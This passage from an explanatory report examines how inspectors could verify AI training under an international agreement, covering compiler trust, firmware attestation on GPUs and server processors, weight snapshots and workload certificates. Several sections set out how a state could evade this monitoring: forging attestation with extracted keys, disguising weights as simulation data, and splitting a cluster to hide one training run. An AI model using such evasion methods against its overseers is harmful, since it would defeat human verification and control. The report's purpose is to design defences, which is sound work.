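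### A corrupt compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a deeper problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the alteration. So the attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into any compiler built from it. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source.

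From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler is clean, but every new copy of the compiler contains both tricks. Reproducible builds do not help if everybody uses the same corrupt compiler, because they all get the same corrupt binary.

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It requires a second compiler from an independent source. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A the suspect binary and T the independent compiler, and write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The tester makes

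B₁ = T(s), then B₂ = B₁(s),

and compares B₂ with A(s).

If A has not been tampered with, A and B₁ are two translations of the same source code. Their bytes will usually differ because different compilers made them, but they should behave the same, so they should produce identical files from the same input s. If A contains Thompson's tricks, A(s) will contain them too and will differ from B₂, which will not contain them.

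The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. T may be slow and have other faults, as long as it does not contain the same tricks. Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted. Two rival states could each repeat the test with a compiler they wrote themselves.

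A successful test shows that the compiler's binary matches its source code, but it doesn't detect flaws in the firmware's source code. An engineer can hide a flaw there just as in a chip design, so reviewers still have to read the code and test it.

The Verifier also has to know that the file it examined is the one on the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware helps to measure itself during start-up, so malicious code could report the hash of an innocent version. They suggest delayering a few chips and reading the memory that holds the first stage. In many boot ROMs, each bit is a physical connection, either present or absent. A 64-kilobyte ROM has 524,288 bits, far fewer than the number of features in a GPU's logic. If the ROM's contents are correct and the circuits work as designed, the ROM can measure the next stage reliably.

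### When firmware signing has failed

Companies with large security teams have often got secure boot wrong. Baker and colleagues list failures at companies including Apple, NVIDIA and SpaceX. One hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. Some products have improved. In the early 2010s, people commonly broke the iPhone's secure boot with publicly known methods, but such methods now work only on phones with software that is several years out of date.

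The closest precedent for enforcing a rule on what GPU owners may compute comes from cryptocurrency. In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would mine Ethereum at half speed, so that more cards would reach gamers. The company explained that the driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another to keep owners from removing the limit. Miners had a strong financial reason to remove it, but in March NVIDIA itself published a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines. The company said it had accidentally left in code meant for internal development.

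The signature checks did not fail here, because the driver came from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA had released it without a working limit. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and still worked with the cards already sold. In May, the company started shipping RTX 3060 cards with a new limit that required a newer driver, so the repair covered only new cards. An anti-rollback counter would not have blocked the faulty driver when it appeared, because that driver was newer than the ones with a working limit.

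The signature check itself was flawed in several generations of AMD processors. AMD signs updates to its processors' microcode, the internal code that controls how they carry out instructions. In February 2025, researchers at Google disclosed that the affected processors would accept microcode that AMD had not signed, because the check used an unsuitable hash function. To demonstrate the flaw, they loaded microcode that made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. An attacker needed administrator rights, which a Prover has on its own servers. Those may well include the server that gives an accelerator its instructions.

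AMD could fix this flaw with updates that corrected the check. But a processor loses its microcode updates when it is switched off, so the server's start-up firmware has to load the correction each time. A Prover that wanted to preserve the flaw could keep the old start-up firmware, so the Verifier would need proof that the update was in place. AMD's server processors can sign such proof with a key that depends on the firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for these keys from one generation, EPYC Milan. Anyone with that seed could make an outdated processor look up to date.

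Flaws in the boot ROM are worse, because they affect the first check, on which all the later ones depend. In 2018, researchers published such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch game console. A similar flaw in iPhones from the 4S to the X became public in 2019. In both cases, a person with physical access to the device, which a Prover also has to its accelerators, could run code that the device's maker had not signed. Neither company could fix the devices it had already sold, and only later models were safe.

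Some designers reserve fuses for small corrections to the boot ROM, and OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes such a scheme. The Tegra X1 also had such fuses, but the manufacturer locked them before the consoles left the factory. Leaving them unlocked would have allowed a repair, but anyone able to write to them could also have altered the first code the chip runs. If a design has such fuses, the Verifier must check their contents along with the ROM and find out who can still change them.

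If the ROM can't be corrected, the remaining options are to stop relying on the chips' reports or to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

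## How a chip proves remotely which firmware it runs

Even if a chip's boot ROM has no flaws, a Verifier in another country cannot watch the chip start. The Verifier has to request a report of which firmware the chip loaded, and both the request and the report pass through machines that the Prover owns. Attestation makes a false report hard to produce. The chip returns a signed statement identifying its hardware and the firmware it is running, and the Verifier compares this with what it expects.

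### The exchange

The Verifier starts by sending the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip takes the hashes it recorded while starting, adds the nonce and signs the whole package with its attestation key. If N is the nonce and m₁ to mₙ are the hashes, the reply consists of

N, m₁, m₂, …, mₙ and a signature on N ‖ m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ … ‖ mₙ.

The Verifier accepts the reply only if it passes four checks.

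1. The signature matches the public key in the chip's certificate.
2. The certificate leads back to a root authority that the Verifier accepts, and nobody has revoked any certificate along the way.
3. N is the number that the Verifier has just sent.
4. Each hash is one of the reference values for the component it describes.

The nonce stops the Prover from saving one good reply and resending it every month. The Verifier also needs the reference values to check whether genuine hashes belong to firmware that keeps a log.

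*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out common names for the parties to such an exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal standard. The "Verifier", which may be just a program, compares the evidence with the reference values, and the "Relying Party" acts on the result. An inspectorate would want to fill both roles.

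| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Who usually fills it for an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed hashes | The GPU, in the Prover's building |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device measures and signs properly | NVIDIA, through the device certificate |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the hashes that approved firmware should produce | NVIDIA, through an online service |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | NVIDIA's software, on the customer's machine |
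| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The customer, or an inspectorate under a treaty |

Birkholz and colleagues note that the Endorser and the Reference Value Provider are each typically a manufacturer. A dishonest designer that fills both roles can therefore make all four checks succeed.

The Verifier can take over part of both roles. Birkholz and colleagues describe a Verifier that stores the keys of particular devices after analysing their security, so it no longer has to trust every device the manufacturer endorses. The Verifier can also calculate its own reference values if the designer discloses the source code and the build is reproducible. But somebody still has to vouch for the root of trust, because it produces no evidence about itself.

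A device can also collect a signed result from one checker and show it to others, which RFC 9334 calls the passport model. If the chip's designer ran the checking service, an inspectorate that accepted that result would depend on the designer for almost everything. The inspectorate should ask for the raw evidence instead.

### What an NVIDIA GPU reports

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs offer attestation as part of Confidential Computing. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, a type of firmware the GPU's owner can replace.

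The checking software reads these version numbers and downloads the matching lists of reference values from NVIDIA's online service. Each list carries a signature, which the software traces back to a root certificate it already holds. The software then compares the records with the values on the lists. If any record does not match, the software treats the GPU as being in an unexpected state. If they all match, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

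The software uses the report to choose which lists to download, so a pass shows only that the GPU runs some version for which NVIDIA supplies a list. In the earlier example, version 4 keeps no log, but a GPU running it would pass if NVIDIA still supplied a list for it. The Verifier therefore needs its own rule to reject version 4.

The records are also hard to interpret. If the Prover changes a setting that the GPU measures, one of the hashes will change, but the Verifier would need NVIDIA to explain which setting changed and what it does.

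### Combining evidence from the processor and the GPU

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not the training program, which the server's CPU sends to the GPU later. To learn about that program, the Verifier also needs evidence from the CPU.

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory so that the operator's other software cannot read or alter it. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

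The processor also signs a report, which contains a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this report and the GPU's report work together on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. A remote party checks both reports, and the GPU releases the keys that encrypt its traffic only after the attestation chain proves valid. The links between the GPUs are also encrypted, whereas on the H100, the mode that let one virtual machine use several GPUs left those links unencrypted to gain speed.

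Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesting parts a composite device. One part, the lead Attester, collects the other parts' evidence and reports how the parts fit together. They add that evidence must be securely tied to the environment it describes, because otherwise someone could submit a report from a more trustworthy machine instead.

Cloud customers use these mechanisms to protect their data from the company that runs the servers. The checking software runs in the customer's own virtual machine, which is reasonable because the customer wants an accurate result. Under a treaty, the Prover may be both the customer and the operator, and it could program its virtual machine to report a successful check regardless of the real result. The Verifier therefore has to send its own nonce and examine the signed reports itself. An agreement would also have to require Confidential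 Computing, because the Prover could otherwise leave it switched off.

### What outsiders could not find out

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to leave several questions open because NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant components closed.

Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk named the FSP, the security processor that starts first, while NVIDIA's patents named SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that the customer already trusts. But it matters to a Verifier who distrusts NVIDIA and wants to review the responsible processor's design or examine that processor under a microscope.

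The researchers also tested the firewall that stops the server from reading the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. They read about 4.2 million addresses with Confidential Computing switched on. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. No public documentation explains what each register does, and the researchers asked NVIDIA why these 1,042 need to stay visible.

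The driver and the GPU encrypted the contents of the commands that passed between them but left some of the accompanying information readable and open to alteration. Gu and colleagues judged that someone who controls the server could exploit this to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which might partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's operations.

The researchers could not tell whether data was protected at all when it moved through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. The CUDA software that moves the data and launches the programs is closed-source, so they could only describe what it should encrypt. This is probably the most important gap for a Verifier, because model weights and training data travel this way. The tests also covered one GPU at a time, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

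This means that a Verifier would have to rely on NVIDIA's account of much of how the GPU's reports are produced, though it is not evidence that the reports are false.

### Google and AMD

Google rents out servers with H100s in confidential mode. It announced the service in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. The GPUs prove their identity through NVIDIA's certificates. Google does not appear to have published a similarly detailed account of attestation on its own TPUs.

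AMD's best-documented contribution is SEV-TIO, a server processor technology that lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and firmware before giving the device direct access to protected memory. Intel's TDX Connect is similar. Both use an industry protocol, SPDM, so they could in principle work with accelerators from any company. Less is public about attestation on AMD's own accelerators, though the MI400 series reportedly supports it.

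### The hours before and after a report

The nonce proves that the chip signed its reply after the Verifier sent the question, but it doesn't show when the chip recorded the hashes. The chip may have recorded them when it started, perhaps three weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues write that a nonce leaves the time between creating and collecting the evidence unknown, and that a device's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

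The reply therefore describes only the chip's most recent start-up. A Prover that knows when the question will arrive can still use the trick that Shavit anticipated and give only genuine replies, by running version 4 for most of the month and starting version 5, which keeps a log, just before it answers.

If the chip had a trustworthy clock of its own, it could sign the time of each start-up. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected environments have to get the time from a clock outside them. Here, that clock would belong to the Prover.

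The Prover could also change what a chip does without restarting it, by exploiting a flaw in version 5 while that firmware is running. The code in memory would change, but the recorded hash would not. A separate security processor could hash the running firmware again at intervals. That would help if the Prover could not reach the security processor through the same flaw.

### Covering the gaps

Secure boot that nobody can switch off, combined with an anti-rollback counter, works whenever the chip has power, even if the Verifier never sends a query. It still depends on whoever holds the signing key, so it is better suited to a regulator that trusts the chip's designer than to a Verifier facing a rival state. Baker and colleagues list two tasks among the remaining research: producing openly published, thoroughly vetted secure boot designs and getting chipmakers to adopt them.

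A counter could show whether the chip restarted between two of the Verifier's questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the components that such systems could use. The chip would increase the counter at every start-up and put the number in each signed reply. In the following example, the Verifier asks once a week.

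| Date of reply | Start-ups so far | Firmware running | What the Verifier can infer about the past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 412 | Version 5 | Nothing yet |
| 8 March | 412 | Version 5 | The chip did not restart, so nobody loaded other firmware |
| 15 March | 415 | Version 5 | The chip started three times, and the first two times it may have loaded something else |
| 22 March | 415 | Version 5 | The chip did not restart |

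The boot ROM or a fixed circuit has to increase the counter before any changeable firmware runs, or unapproved firmware could skip that step. If the counter burned one fuse per start-up, a chip that restarted once a day would use up 128 fuses in about four months. Rewritable memory lasts longer, but the Prover might be able to restore an old value.

A counter that rises only when a chip runs unsigned firmware would need far fewer fuses, but it would miss version 4, which has a valid signature. A better record would include the hash of every firmware version the chip has started. No counter of this kind would detect the Prover exploiting a flaw without restarting the chip.

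Randomly timed questions need less from the hardware, since chips that already support attestation can answer them. Suppose a Prover has a million accelerators and uses 1,000 of them for 30 days a year with firmware that keeps no log. The chance that one question, sent to a random chip at a random moment of the year, reaches a chip that is cheating at the time is

1,000 / 1,000,000 × 30 / 365 ≈ 0.000082.

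For a 95% chance of catching the Prover at least once, the Verifier needs about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000082) ≈ 36,500

questions a year, or 100 a day across the whole stock. This is far cheaper than destroying chips to inspect them under a microscope.

The calculation assumes that the Prover does not have time to restart a chip before answering. The Verifier can enforce this by setting a deadline that leaves enough time for an honest answer but not for a restart. The Prover also has a reason to avoid restarting, because the chip would lose the part of the model it was training unless the Prover had saved it elsewhere.

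The Verifier could also challenge all the chips at once, which would stop a Prover from moving a forbidden run to chips that had already responded that day. RFC 9334 describes a way to send many devices the same changing number, so the Verifier does not have to keep a separate nonce for each.

A chip that does not answer is harder to deal with. Accelerators break down, and if 0.1% of a million are out of service at any time, that is 1,000 chips. The Prover could claim that the 1,000 chips in the forbidden run were broken, so the Verifier needs a way to check whether they were.

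Power readings could help here, because a broken accelerator should draw very little. An H100 can use up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them at full load would use

1,000 × 0.7 kW = 700 kW.

In a building with 10,000 busy accelerators, this is 10% of the accelerators' power and should be easy to see. Spread across a million accelerators, it is 0.1%, and a meter for the whole site might miss it. So the meters would have to be close to the chips, which means installing many of them in a building that the Prover controls.

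Baker and colleagues treat such sensors as a separate layer of verification that does not depend on the chip's own reports. They propose comparing the measurements with the power that the declared work should have needed. Someone still has to build or identify suitable sensors and develop ways to predict the power use of a given training job. A power meter also cannot identify firmware. If the Prover declares permitted work but runs a forbidden job that uses the same amount of electricity, the reading will match the prediction.

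On existing hardware, sending chips random questions with a short deadline looks like the best starting point, with power readings or inspections for chips that fail to answer. A start-up counter in future chips would let the Verifier question them less often. All of these measures except the power readings depend on the Prover being unable to forge a chip's signature.

### Forged evidence from server processors

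In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that were fully up to date and that Intel's status information described as trusted. An attacker with such a key can forge the processor's signature on a report about a protected virtual machine that does not exist, and the report passes the Verifier's checks.

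The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as if it came from their own, and so passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU work without any protection. The secure tie between evidence and machine should have prevented this substitution, but it depends on the processor, which is the lead Attester on such a server. Once an attacker can sign for the processor, nothing reliable connects the GPU's report to the machine doing the work.

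The attack requires physical access to the server, SecurityWeek reported. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and write that a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000. A Prover would need to buy the equipment only once, and the researchers state that a single extracted key can sign forged reports on any processor. The Verifier could limit the damage by accepting reports only from processors on its register, but the Prover also owns those and could attack them one by one.

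The researchers do not report extracting a key from a GPU. If an accelerator's own firmware wrote the training log and signed it with the accelerator's device key, this attack alone would not let the Prover forge the log. The Prover could still fake evidence about the program that the processor sent to the GPU, so the Verifier should not rely on the processor for that evidence.

The results apply to many current servers. *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and mentions two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, on the third generation. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to stop similar earlier attacks.

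Attackers can exploit other weaknesses without physical access, as in the software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers since 2022 on flaws in AMD's technology and four on flaws in Intel's. Companies can often fix these flaws with updates, and the Verifier can then require the fixed version. But Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has ruled out an update for the weakness they used, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

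### When the owner is the attacker

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel replied that the research did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks were out of scope.

NVIDIA's protection builds on the processor's and relies on the same assumptions. According to Gu and colleagues, it also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. They consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk would discourage a thief with one stolen GPU, but a state with a million GPUs could ruin a few hundred while learning how to carry out such an attack.

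The exclusions are reasonable for ordinary cloud business. The customer chooses a company that keeps strangers out of its data centres and would lose customers if it tampered with its own servers. The technology then protects against hackers and against faults in the operator's software. Under a verification agreement, the operator is the Prover, and the Verifier cannot count on it to keep attackers away from the machines. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call robust protection against tampering essential, potentially even against tampering by states.

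Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem that processes millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet uses Intel's technology so that its users do not have to trust the people who operate its servers. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator, who like a Prover has possession of the machines, could extract secrets and profit from other people's transactions without being detected.

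After the researchers disclosed the attack, several blockchain projects started checking that the processors they rely on are in secure data centres. This helps if a third party runs the data centre. In a treaty, proof of location would show that the processor was in the Prover's own building, where the Prover could open the server, so the Verifier would have to guard the servers itself or be able to tell afterwards whether anyone had opened them.

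## The software that monitors training, and what it can see

Even on a genuine chip that has started only approved firmware, the monitoring software can read little more than numbers in memory and instructions for multiplying and adding them. The chip doesn't label the numbers as neural network weights or, for example, wind speeds in a weather simulation. The software has to work out what they represent, or the Prover has to declare it in a form the Verifier can test.

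Suppose a Prover runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days. It registers the job as a climate simulation but is really training a language model. At the chips' full theoretical speed, this comes to

1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds × 30 days ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about what Shavit lists for PaLM, a large language model that Google trained in 2022. Real training runs rarely get much above half the theoretical speed, so this one would probably take two months or more, but 30 days keeps the arithmetic simple.

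### Taking a weight snapshot

Shavit's weight snapshots work as follows.

1. The firmware interrupts the chip at a random moment. In Shavit's example, this happens to each chip once every ten days on average.
2. The chip pauses so that the firmware can copy the weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard. Training updates the shard after every step, so the memory always contains the latest version.
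3. The server's processor saves the copy in the Prover's own storage, and the firmware computes its hash.
4. The firmware writes the hash to memory on the chip that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and resumes work only when the server acknowledges it.
5. When the Verifier later asks about the hash, the Prover has to produce the matching copy and a record of the training run it came from.

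The Verifier has to keep very little data. PaLM's 540 billion weights, at two bytes each and spread evenly over 1,000 chips, make shards of about 1.1 gigabytes. The run would produce about 3,000 snapshots in 30 days. The copies would take up about 3 terabytes of the Prover's storage, while the Verifier's 3,000 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up less than 100 kilobytes.

The Prover must not be able to predict when the chip's memory will be checked. An H100 can send its entire 80 gigabytes of memory to the server in about two seconds, so a Prover with a few seconds' warning could move the real weights out and put an innocuous model in their place. If the chip's designer can predict its random numbers, the designer can give the Prover that warning.

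At one snapshot every ten days, the chance that a particular chip has taken at least one by the end of the run is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 0.95.

More frequent snapshots would raise this figure but slow down training, because the chips work in step and may all have to wait while one pauses. If each pause lasted one second, a run on 1,000 chips with 100 pauses a day would lose about 0.1% of its time, while a run on 100,000 chips with 10,000 pauses a day would lose nearly 12%. Shavit writes that Provers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

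Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut the loss on the larger run to about 1.2%, but only 26% of its chips would hold a snapshot after 30 days. Inspectors would then have to examine nearly four times as many chips if the hashes stay on the chips. If the chips send their hashes to a server, the lower rate matters little, because 100,000 chips would still report about 30,000 snapshots in a month.

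### Matching the snapshot to a training run

The training transcript that explains a snapshot must include the run's random seed, the training data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of these files, and later loads the files themselves onto the trusted cluster.

Repeating the whole run there would take as much computing as the original, and small variations in the hardware would make the two runs drift apart. The Verifier instead picks a few checkpoints, trains from each of them for k steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript. It accepts the segment if

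‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε,

where Wᵢ₊ₖ is the checkpoint that the Prover reported, W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the Verifier's own result, the bars measure the distance between them and ε allows for the hardware's variations.

This test comes from research on "proof of learning", which is meant to establish who trained a model. In that research, the forger is a thief who has the finished model but not its training record, whereas here it is the Prover, which has the true record and can alter it. Shavit also allows for a Prover willing to use more computing on the forgery than it used on the training.

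The Prover could attempt simple forgeries, such as presenting a snapshot of trained weights as a model's random starting weights, or reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, so the Verifier can regenerate them.

Baker and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the Prover joins genuine segments from different runs, so that only the joins are false. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and one false join, re-running 20 random segments has a 2% chance of finding it. The Verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Another test relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just trained on. A checkpoint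 that doesn't show this effect probably did not come from the stated data.

The Prover could also have to commit to its settings and ordered data before the run starts, by having the chips log a hash of them. At that point the Prover doesn't know when the firmware will take snapshots or what weights they will contain, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to them. Shavit notes that this is hard to extend to some reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data as it goes. AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

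Baker and colleagues add that if the Verifier can account for all the computing that the Prover's chips do, the Prover has little computing left over for making forgeries. This helps only if the Verifier knows about all the chips.

None of these tests is a proof. Shavit writes that a proof would have to show that an honest transcript almost always passes, that the Verifier's check takes no more than a stated time J, and that no method can forge a passing transcript in less than a much longer time F. He leaves finding a protocol that meets these conditions to future work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the existing methods as heuristic and found none that could handle the largest training runs without prohibitive overhead.

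The Verifier has one advantage, because the Prover must hand in its hashes before it learns how they will be tested. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### Declaring a job before it starts

Baker and colleagues' workload certificates require the Prover to describe a job before it runs. They depend on system software, the layer between the firmware and the Prover's own programs. Secure boot stops the Prover from replacing this software. When the Prover loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference (using a finished model). It also lists the memory locations or data packets that will hold the weights, the training data and any user data. It does not need to declare the code separately, because the system software receives the actual code.

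The system software then checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. During training, for example, the chips regularly pool their updates to the weights. If the memory that supposedly holds the weights plays no part in this, the declaration is probably false. Looking only at what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough, because the Prover could encode a trained model in harmless-looking output and the cluster can generate its own training data.

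The system software can run these tests and sign the result. The Verifier can also run them in an isolated environment on the Prover's chips, which keeps the tests secret from the Prover and returns only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Or the system software can sign a log of the data so that the tests can run later on the trusted cluster. The tests can also check compliance with the rule itself, for instance by confirming that a model passed a required safety evaluation.

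The tests are easier if the Prover has to write its code in a standard form. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), with gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ)).

Here Wᵢ denotes the weights at step i, and f(Xᵢ) is the output of the model with those weights on a batch of data Xᵢ. L measures the model's error, and the gradient gᵢ describes how that error would change if each weight changed slightly. The update rule u computes the change in the weights from the gradients so far. Most common training methods fit this pattern.

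Without such a requirement, the Prover could submit "training" code that simply copies finished weights out of the supposed training data. The equation rules this out, because the weights can change only through gradients. The Verifier could also limit u to fewer than 10,000 characters of code and calculate the gradients with its own program. Any hidden code would then mostly have to be in f and L, so the Verifier can concentrate on those. Fast code is often hard to read, so the Prover might have to submit a readable version alongside the one it runs, and the Verifier would check that their outputs agree.

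### Showing that no certificate is missing

Certificates for permitted jobs prove little if the Prover can delete the certificates for forbidden ones. Baker and colleagues list four remedies, which a Verifier could combine.

A secure counter on the chip goes up by one with every certificate. If the chip reports 57 and the Verifier has received 56, one is missing. The counter must also include certificates still in preparation, or the Prover could hide a forbidden job by cutting the power just before it ended. It needs enough steps for every certificate in the chip's life. A chip that runs ten jobs a day for five years needs more than 18,000 steps, which would require a large number of fuses.

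Each chip could keep its certificates in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. When the chip starts, the Verifier sends it a secret password, which it stores in the same memory. If the chip can still return the password months later, it has had power the whole time and nothing has wiped its certificates. But a power cut would wipe the certificates even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

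Compute accounting compares the chip-hours on the certificates with the chips' known capacity. In the example, 1,000 chips were available for 720 hours each, or 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates add up to 700,000, the remaining 20,000 are unexplained, which is too few for a run of this size. The Prover can try to cheat by overstating how long its permitted jobs took, for example by claiming to have repeated a calculation that it ran once, or by including code that the chips never run. It could also run the chips faster than their rated speed and do more in an hour than the Verifier thinks possible.

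The fourth remedy is offline licensing, under which a chip has to hand over its certificates regularly to keep working at full speed.

These remedies show that the set of certificates is complete, but the certificates can still be false. In the example, the Prover submits a certificate for all 720,000 chip-hours and falsely describes the work as "climate simulation".

### The false climate simulation

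Until somebody finds a reliable way to tell training from other scientific work, Shavit would let the Prover exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. A Prover that could exempt 1% of its million accelerators would have 10,000 unmonitored chips, ten times as many as it needs for this run. Shavit hopes Verifiers could use their leverage to reduce the exempt share over time.

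The firmware could instead take snapshots of memory and code during every job and leave classifying the jobs for later. The Verifier would then have about 3,000 hashes from the supposed simulation, and the Prover would have to produce the matching snapshots. But the Prover could have disguised the weights in memory during the job. For example, it could store a weight of 0.37 as 280.37, which looks like a temperature in kelvin, and have the program subtract 280 each time it needed the weight. The snapshots would be accurate, but nobody inspecting them would see a neural network.

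Re-running part of the simulation should expose the disguise. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier check a physics simulation much as it would a training run, by starting the declared program from one saved state and confirming that it arrives at the next. Weights disguised as temperatures would fail this check because they change to reduce a language model's errors, not according to the physics of the atmosphere.

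A more careful Prover could run a real but smaller simulation in half of the memory and train its model in the other half. The Verifier therefore has to demand an explanation for the whole memory, not only the part the Prover points to. It also has to know how long the simulation should take, or the Prover could report a 15-day simulation as a 30-day one.

Such a check can require more memory than a small trusted cluster has, since 1,000 H100s have 80 terabytes in total. The Verifier might instead re-run the simulation for one region of the globe, using the saved values along its borders. The check also requires the Prover to disclose the program. A climate institute may not mind, but a weapons laboratory that simulates explosions certainly would, and a government could try to hide a training run by claiming it was a weapons simulation.

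The Verifier could avoid much of this problem by not letting the Prover claim that a job on AI chips is non-AI scientific work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could move such work to chips not specialised for AI. It could also use neural networks for the same task, as some weather services already do, and declare the job as AI. Either change would take up some scientists' time and money. For a treaty between rivals, this still looks better than relying on a method for recognising disguised training, because nobody has found one yet.

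Automatic classification is cheaper but weaker. Large-scale training tends to keep many chips running at a steady high rate, and the chips communicate in recognisable patterns. In a climate simulation, by contrast, each chip exchanges data mainly with those simulating neighbouring areas. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers trained on such signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If they also mistook 5% of other jobs for AI training, 1,000 such jobs would cause 50 false alarms.

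The bigger problem is that this result comes from users who were not trying to hide anything. O'Gara and colleagues note that a Prover could obscure the pattern by adding irrelevant calculations.

### Unmonitored machines in the same cluster

The Prover could also connect monitored accelerators to machines that keep no log. Baker and colleagues describe clusters where unmonitored chips exchange data with monitored ones without recording it, or where a server's processor sends an accelerator instructions that appear in no certificate.

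They suggest having the chips require certificates from one another, and also having the processor that manages the job list every chip in the cluster on the workload certificate, so that additions and omissions would show up. Encrypted links, repeated challenges or cameras could then make it hard to swap a machine after the initial check. But the list is only as reliable as the processor that writes it, and signing keys have been extracted from Intel and AMD server processors, which is a reason not to rely on the list alone.

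A subtler approach is to use only monitored accelerators but misreport how they work together. The Prover divides its 1,000 chips into ten groups of 100 and declares ten separate training runs, each of about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. If the agreement forbids runs above 10²⁴, all ten look legal. But a few compromised machines carry averaged gradients between the groups, so all ten are training one model. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the Prover would have to compromise only those machines.

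The connection between the groups could be slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained at several sites that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. No single device reveals the whole arrangement. A server's processor may have data only on its own connections, and network cards and switches have data only on the devices directly attached to them.

Training transcripts help somewhat here. If the Verifier re-runs a segment of one group's declared run, the resulting weights should not match the real ones, which also include what the model learned from the other groups' data. To hide the mismatch, the Prover would have to pass off the incoming gradients as training data. Baker and colleagues propose several tests for suspicious data, such as comparing word frequencies with those in ordinary text or asking the Prover to show where a random sample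 came from. Nobody has shown that such tests work against a Prover that has prepared for them. O'Gara and colleagues expect that better methods for training across distant sites will make a cluster's true size harder to establish.

### Logging, reporting and refusing to run

Monitoring software can record what a chip does, send the record to somebody, or stop the chip from working. Each additional function gives the Verifier more information or control, but also adds parts that have to work correctly.

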